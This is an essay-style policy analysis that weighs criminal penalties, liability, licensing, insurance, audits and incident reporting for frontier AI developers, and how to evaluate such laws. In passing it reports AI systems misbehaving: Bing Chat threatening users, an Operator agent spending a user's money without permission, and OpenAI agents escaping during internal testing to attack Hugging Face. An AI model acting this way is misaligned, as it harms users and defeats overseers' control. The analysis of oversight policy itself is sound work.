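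The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to check predictions against. If they are right, a break-even analysis can't justify either imposing or rejecting a penalty for that danger, since a legislator who says the risk is too small to act on is also estimating it.

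The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. On Weil's figures, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction amounts to an expected loss of $80 billion a year, so a 2.5% cut in that risk would justify the penalty's cost. But with a loss that large, almost any measure passes the test. The same arithmetic could justify either banning an AI system because it might kill everyone or subsidizing the same system because it might prevent a deadly pandemic.

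The $2 billion cost could be wrong too. Galasso and Luo estimated that lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials cost patients and firms at least $4.1 billion a year, in a single industry. If an AI penalty cost $20 billion a year by delaying useful products, it would not be worth it even if it completely removed a 1% risk.

### Acting on weak evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because some harms are hard to measure and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause.

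A good safety record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight. AI developers' record of avoiding catastrophes is similarly weak evidence that their next models will be safe.

Industries have also called for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues found very similar language in a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but people remember tobacco because the danger was real. Estimating how often early warnings deserve action would also require counting the products that people feared but that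 proved harmless.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that prevention is worth more when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a response, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But they add that to prevent a harm, lawmakers must predict it, and they may write a rule that is too broad. That is a particular danger with general-purpose AI because it has so many uses.

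Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had company ties, including to Meta, that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

Prison is one of the hardest policies to undo, which is one of several reasons to demand more evidence for it than for other rules. The state can refund a fine it should not have imposed, but it can't give back years in prison. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court presumes that a crime requires fault when the penalty and stigma are severe.

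A vague offence makes this worse, because people can't tell in advance whether they are breaking the law. According to their summary, Sanders and Casar's bill would cover a system that someone could easily modify to match human abilities, so an engineer would have to foresee what other people might do with it. Lawmakers can write a clearer offence by punishing a missing safeguard. For example, US federal law makes it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such a failure.

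An unreliable test for the forbidden technology could also lead prosecutors to accuse innocent people. Suppose 2 of 100 models have a forbidden capability, and a test detects both but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98. The test would flag about seven models, five of them legal, so a court that relied on it alone would convict more innocent developers than guilty ones.

The losses a penalty might cause can also be irreversible, since changing the law later can't bring back a patient who died waiting for a new drug. Slabe observes that society loses very little when some transport of nuclear waste is deterred, because that activity serves one purpose. AI has far more uses, so society could lose much more if penalties frightened careful developers out of useful work.

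These two positions are largely compatible. Casper and colleagues mainly defend rules that would produce more evidence, while Bommasani and his co-authors demand strong evidence only for rules that commit a government heavily. A legislature could accept both by asking for little evidence before it requires reports and inspections, more before it imposes large fines, and the most before it imprisons anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom of California took a similar approach. He vetoed the 2024 bill, saying that policy must have an empirical basis, but a year later he signed SB 53, which makes developers report critical safety incidents. Precaution is a good reason to act early, but a much weaker reason to choose prison over a licence that could prevent the same disaster without convicting anyone.

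### Grounds that do not depend on deterrence

A legislator might support a penalty even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

**Desert.** Someone who knowingly exposes thousands of people to a serious danger may deserve punishment even if nobody is hurt, as a drunk driver does. This justifies punishing only the people at fault, in proportion to what they did, so it doesn't support convicting an executive who took every reasonable precaution. American law sometimes goes further. Slabe cites two Supreme Court decisions that upheld convictions of senior officers who had neither committed the offence nor known about it, although an officer could escape conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it. Punishing a company raises a similar problem because it harms shareholders and employees, many of whom had no say in the decision.

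**Marking conduct as wrongful.** Slabe argues that damages only transfer money, while a conviction condemns what a company did. If condemnation is meant to change attitudes in the industry, its effect on behaviour needs evidence as much as deterrence does. If public condemnation is valuable in itself, no such evidence is necessary, but a legislature should still ask whether it needs a criminal court to condemn a company. An official inquiry can also state publicly that a company acted wrongly, and can do so after every serious incident, whereas Slabe expects convictions to be rare.

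**Incapacitation.** A state can prevent harm by closing a company or imprisoning its head, but only if it acts before the disaster. If five developers each accounted for a fifth of the total risk, closing one would cut the risk by 20% at most, and by less if its engineers took their methods to the other four. Imprisoning one chief executive would do even less if his deputy continued the project. Slabe mentions narrower orders a court could make after a conviction, such as withdrawing a model or making the company run a safety programme under supervision. These restrain the dangerous activity without destroying the rest of the business. A regulator could have the power to make the same orders without a criminal trial.

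The need to compensate victims is a good argument for liability, especially strict liability, even if lawsuits don't make anyone more careful. It doesn't justify prison, or fines, which go to the state. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that lawsuits serve some victims badly, such as people who can't afford a lawyer and large groups whose members each lose a small amount. For example, in 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. Nobody would hire a lawyer over that, even if the same fault cost a million customers $31 million in total.

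*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a fund that would pay victims quickly without establishing who was at fault. Like insurance, the fund would encourage care only if careless developers had to pay more into it. No ordinary fund could compensate the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster.

### Comparing the gentler measures

A penalty can pass the break-even test and still be the wrong choice. In this invented example, a disaster would again cause $1 trillion in harm.

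| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in risk | Net yearly benefit if the chance is 1% | Net yearly benefit if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections with small fines | $0.5 billion | 15% | $1 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Severe penalty | $2 billion | 25% | $0.5 billion | $23 billion |
| Both | $2.5 billion | 30% | $0.5 billion | $27.5 billion |

If the yearly chance is 1%, the severe penalty is worth more than it costs, but inspections alone are better. If the chance is 10%, the legislature should adopt both the penalty and inspections. People who disagree about the risk can therefore reasonably disagree about the penalty, even if they agree on how well each measure works.

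Curl and Rozenshtein conclude from research on crime that governments may gain more from monitoring AI developers than from raising penalties, though they don't test this on companies. They suggest that lawmakers ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are large enough to deter. An official can check whether a developer submitted a model for review much more easily than whether its internal practices match its public promises.

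Suppose five developers each commit one serious breach a year. A $1 billion fine with a 2% chance of punishment and a $100 million fine with a 20% chance both give an expected fine of $20 million per breach. Regulators would punish someone about once in ten years with the larger fine and about once a year with the smaller one. More frequent punishment would remind executives that the law applies to them and show regulators which breaches are common. A mistaken fine would also cost the company a tenth as much. But the government would have to pay for more inspectors, and neither fine would deter a breach worth more than $20 million to the developer.

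**Duties to report.** A severe penalty for an incident can lead developers to hide it even when the law requires them to report it. Suppose a safety incident carries a $50 million fine, failing to report it carries another $1 million, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming to light. Hiding the incident costs the developer $10.2 million on average, while reporting it costs $50 million. If the law reduced the fine to $5 million for incidents that developers reported promptly, reporting would be cheaper than hiding. Developers would also have less reason to prevent incidents, so lawmakers should not remove the fine altogether.

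Protecting employees who speak up makes hiding an incident riskier. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to recommend whether developers should have to report every loss of control over a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Such a rule could cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

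Licensing requires developers to show that a system is safe before they proceed, so nobody has to trace a harm or prove guilt afterwards. It still needs a penalty for developers who proceed without a licence, but that offence is much easier to define and prove than the offence of building a superintelligence. The risk is that officials will refuse safe products or approve whatever large companies want.

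A narrower version appears in a federal bill that Anthropic supports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models periodically. Blocking a release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. A licence meant to prevent such incidents would also have to cover testing and internal use.

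A legislature could require developers to insure against harm they couldn't pay for themselves, and make proof of insurance a condition of a licence. It would first have to find out whether insurers would sell enough cover. If they wouldn't, the rule would amount to a ban on frontier AI.

**Liability relief in return for audits.** Haykel describes legal immunity as a "carrot" that could persuade developers to accept outside audits and disclose more about their work. California considered a milder form in an early version of SB 813, which would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A victim could still have won by proving otherwise. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes this kind of protection as a possible alternative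 to "heavy-handed regulation".

The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 dropped the presumption. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and in a lawsuit over harm an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the phrase is unclear. Developers who can't tell how much an audit will protect them have less reason to pay for one.

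But stronger protection gives a developer less reason to take safety measures the auditor didn't ask for. Suppose a victim with a $200 million claim would win half the time against a developer without an audit and 20% of the time against one with an audit. The audit then saves the developer $60 million in expected damages, but each further dollar of harm the developer prevents saves it only 20 cents instead of 50. Offering protection in exchange for an audit makes people safer only if the audit leads the developer to fix more dangers than it would have fixed out of fear of lawsuits.

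Whether the evidence justifies a penalty depends on the auditor. Under SB 813, a developer can pay its auditor at market rates but can't make the payment depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, bars an auditing firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the matter being audited. Neither rule prevents an auditor from being lenient in the hope of more business, so a state agency should sometimes repeat an audit itself. BSA, a trade association of software companies, complains that California's system could diverge from international standards. A developer might then have to pass several different audits for the same model.

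### Writing a test into the law

Dudley (2025), commenting on draft federal guidance for cost-benefit analysis, recommended adding more detail on designing regulations so that people can learn from their effects, and on evaluating them afterwards. One of the best times for legislators to plan for this is when they write a new penalty, because researchers can't go back later to collect data that nobody recorded.

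Data collection should start a year or two before the penalty does. California has required some incident reports since January 2026, which could provide a baseline. But a baseline is useful only if the definition of an incident stays the same. If California started counting every loss of control in the month a new penalty took effect, it should also keep publishing a count under the old definition. Automatic logs could supplement the reports, for instance by recording every time an AI agent reached a computer it had no permission to use.

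Before the penalty starts, the legislature should also publish which outcomes it will judge and how large a change would count as success, so that nobody can search afterwards for a measure that happened to improve. For AI developers, the outcomes might include unauthorized actions per million hours of agent activity, the share of models that outsiders tested before release, and the number of projects that developers delayed or dropped. The break-even calculation can suggest a target, such as a 20% fall in unauthorized actions, although meeting it doesn't guarantee an equal fall in the risk of disaster.

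Starting the penalty at different times for different companies would provide a comparison group, as Korea's phase-in did, but five frontier developers are too few for a convincing comparison. If lawmakers drew two of the five at random to start first, those two would show the largest improvement one time in ten even if the penalty had no effect, because there are ten possible pairs.

A regulator could get more information by varying the chance of inspection within each company. Before every risky experiment, it could randomly set the chance of inspection at 10% or 50% and tell the developer which. It could then use logs from all the experiments to compare how often developers broke the safety rules in each group. If the five developers ran 200 such experiments between them, and the higher chance of inspection cut the share with violations from 40% to 20%, a statistical test would detect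 the difference almost 90% of the time.

That figure assumes that the experiments are independent, and experiments under the same manager are not. Developers might also save their riskiest steps for experiments that inspectors were less likely to visit, which would exaggerate the effect. To check for this, researchers could see whether violations rose in the group with fewer inspections once the lottery began. The lottery would measure only the effect of more certain punishment. To measure the effect of a larger fine, the legislature could raise the fine for one kind of violation a year before the others.

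Delaying part of a penalty to gather evidence can be dangerous. Suppose the penalty that costs $2 billion a year cuts the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster by 20%. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, waiting a year gives up $2 billion of expected protection and saves $2 billion in costs, so the delay has no net cost. If the chance is 10%, waiting gives up $20 billion of expected protection to save the same $2 billion. A legislature that believes the risk is that high should apply the penalty to everyone at once and vary only the inspections.

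Lawmakers can also make the penalty expire after, say, five years unless the next legislature renews it. They would then have to look at the results, and a failed penalty would not stay in force just because nobody had repealed it. Five years may be too short to measure rare accidents, so the decision would rest mainly on violations and near misses. Developers might also put off expensive safety work in the hope that the law would lapse. Lawmakers could discourage this by ensuring that breaches committed before the expiry date remain punishable after it.
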